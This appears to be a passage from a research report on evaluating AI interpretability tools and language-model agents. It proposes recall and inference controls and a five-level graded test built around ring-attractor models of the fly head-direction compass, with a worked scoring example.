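The inference control did nearly as well as the full prompt, although the difference was statistically significant. This suggests that the model mostly reasoned from the information in the prompt. In the recall control, the model still described direction-selective motion detection for T4a, a well-studied motion-detecting cell type, but its answer for CB0499, a little-studied cell type involved in feeding, was vague and did not mention feeding. The model's recall of the compass neurons is probably closer to its recall of T4a.

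Yin and Cardona also compared one prediction with a paper published after the model's release. The model had described a visual cell type that responds more when other senses are quiet, and the paper's experiments found the same. This is encouraging but only one case, and the similarity scores measure how alike two texts are, not whether they agree about function. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also includes a circuit published after the training cutoffs of some of the models tested. It reports that stronger agents usually proposed well-grounded hypotheses but often failed to test them properly.

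The same controls would work for a heading network. In the recall control, the analyst learns that the network tracks heading but gets no weights or activity. In the inference control, the analyst gets the network with its units in random order and its inputs and outputs under neutral names. Only success in the inference control is evidence for the tool. Even with this masking, two outputs that trace a circle are a strong hint, so the test also needs networks for which the ring attractor is the wrong answer.

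### A graded test

The following test is this report's own construction, not a published benchmark. It has a precedent in *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024), which used simulated attractors to test measures of similarity between networks. Here, a tool has to answer five questions about each network:

- **Variable:** What quantity does the network store, if any?
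- **Geometry:** What shape do the stored states form?
- **Dynamics:** How do the states change with and without a turning signal, and how fast do they drift?
- **Unit classes:** Which units hold the variable, and which update it?
- **New intervention:** What will happen in an experiment that the analyst has not seen?

| Level | What the examiner knows | Correct report | What the result would show |
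|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hand-built ring | Everything | A heading on a ring of stable states, with the right unit classes, turning speed and response to silencing | Failure means that the tool misses the mechanism even in ideal conditions. Success could still come from recall |
| 2. Same ring with cloned units | Everything, including which units are copies | The same mechanism, with the copies grouped | Failure after success at level 1 means that the tool relies on tidy weights |
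| 3. Decoys | Everything, including the absence of a lasting memory | For the relay, a heading that the network receives but does not store. For the leaky memory, a stored heading that fades at a stated rate | A report of a ring attractor is a false positive. Success means that the tool can reject the famous answer |
| 4. Freely trained networks | All weights, but not the mechanism | Whatever mechanism each network has, with a prediction for a new intervention | Correct predictions support the report, and wrong ones refute at least part of it. Agreement with the fly earns nothing |
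| 5. Networks on connectome wiring | Weights, cell types and whether the wiring is real or shuffled | The mechanism of this particular network, including any distorted loop | Success means that the tool copes with irregular wiring. It supports a claim about the fly only for the features that are fair to score |

The first level should include several designs. One is the two-ring network of Hahnloser and colleagues, where a report of separate compass units would be wrong. Another could be the two-variable ring in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, which follows $dr/dt = r(1-r)$ and $d\theta/dt = 0$. Its fixed points are the unstable origin and every point on the stable circle of radius one, so it tests whether a search finds unstable fixed points as well as stable ones.

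One decoy could be a cosine ring with a gain of 0.9 and a time constant of 250 milliseconds. Its bump shrinks to 37 percent of its height in 2.5 seconds but keeps pointing in the same direction.

At the fourth level, the test needs many networks with different random starts, and the analyst should record each prediction before the intervention is run. At the fifth level, the test should not penalize the tool when a shuffled network arranges its headings in a different order from the fly. Liu handled this by decoding each rewired network with its own ring order.

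### Scoring a tool that misses the shifters

Suppose the tool's first network has 32 compass units and two rings of 32 shifter units each, displaced by 45 degrees in opposite directions. The compass units have a gain of 0.5 among themselves, and the shifters supply the remaining gain. The time constant is 250 milliseconds, and the shifters copy the compass bump instantly. A nonlinearity keeps the bump's height constant by scaling all the weights together.

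The tool analyses recordings made while the agent is still and no heading signal is present. It reports that all 96 units form one ring that stores the heading. The examiner then asks what silencing the 32 clockwise shifters would do. The tool's analyst predicts that the bump will stay where it is, because the silenced units are a third of a uniform ring and are spread evenly over all headings, so silencing them favours no direction.

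The cosine ring gives the correct answer. Without the clockwise shifters, the remaining connections are proportional to

$$0.5\cos\Delta + 0.354\cos(\Delta - 45^\circ) = 0.75\cos\Delta + 0.25\sin\Delta$$

The nonlinearity restores the gain of the cosine part to one, which leaves $\cos\Delta + 0.33\sin\Delta$. The bump therefore turns counterclockwise at $0.33/0.25 = 1.33$ radians per second, or 76 degrees per second.

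A complete answer to a question earns two points, and a correct but incomplete answer earns one. The table also includes a score for someone who sees no evidence and describes the fly's compass from memory.

| Question | Tool | Points | Recall alone | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | Heading | 2 | Heading | 2 |
| Geometry | Ring | 2 | Ring | 2 |
| Dynamics | Holds a heading; nothing about turning | 1 | Holds and turns a heading; no speeds | 1 |
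| Unit classes | One class | 0 | Compass and shifters, but not which units | 1 |
| New intervention | No movement | 0 | Counterclockwise, but no speed | 1 |
| Total | | 5 | | 7 |

A person answering from memory outscores the tool on this network, so a total score at the first level is weak evidence of a tool's quality. The result should reverse on the input relay. The tool would detect that the bump fades within half a second after the heading signal is removed, and would report that the network stores nothing. The person relying on memory would again describe a ring attractor with shifters, and would be wrong about the dynamics, the unit classes and the intervention.

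The tool may have scored zero for unit classes because of the recordings it was given. While the agent is still, the shifters' activity exactly matches that of the compass units, so no number of such recordings could distinguish the two. The examiner should repeat the test with recordings of turns, in which one shifter ring becomes more active and the other less. If the tool then finds the shifters, the original recordings were inadequate. If it still finds only one class, researchers could use it to check whether a network stores a heading, but not to learn how the network updates it.
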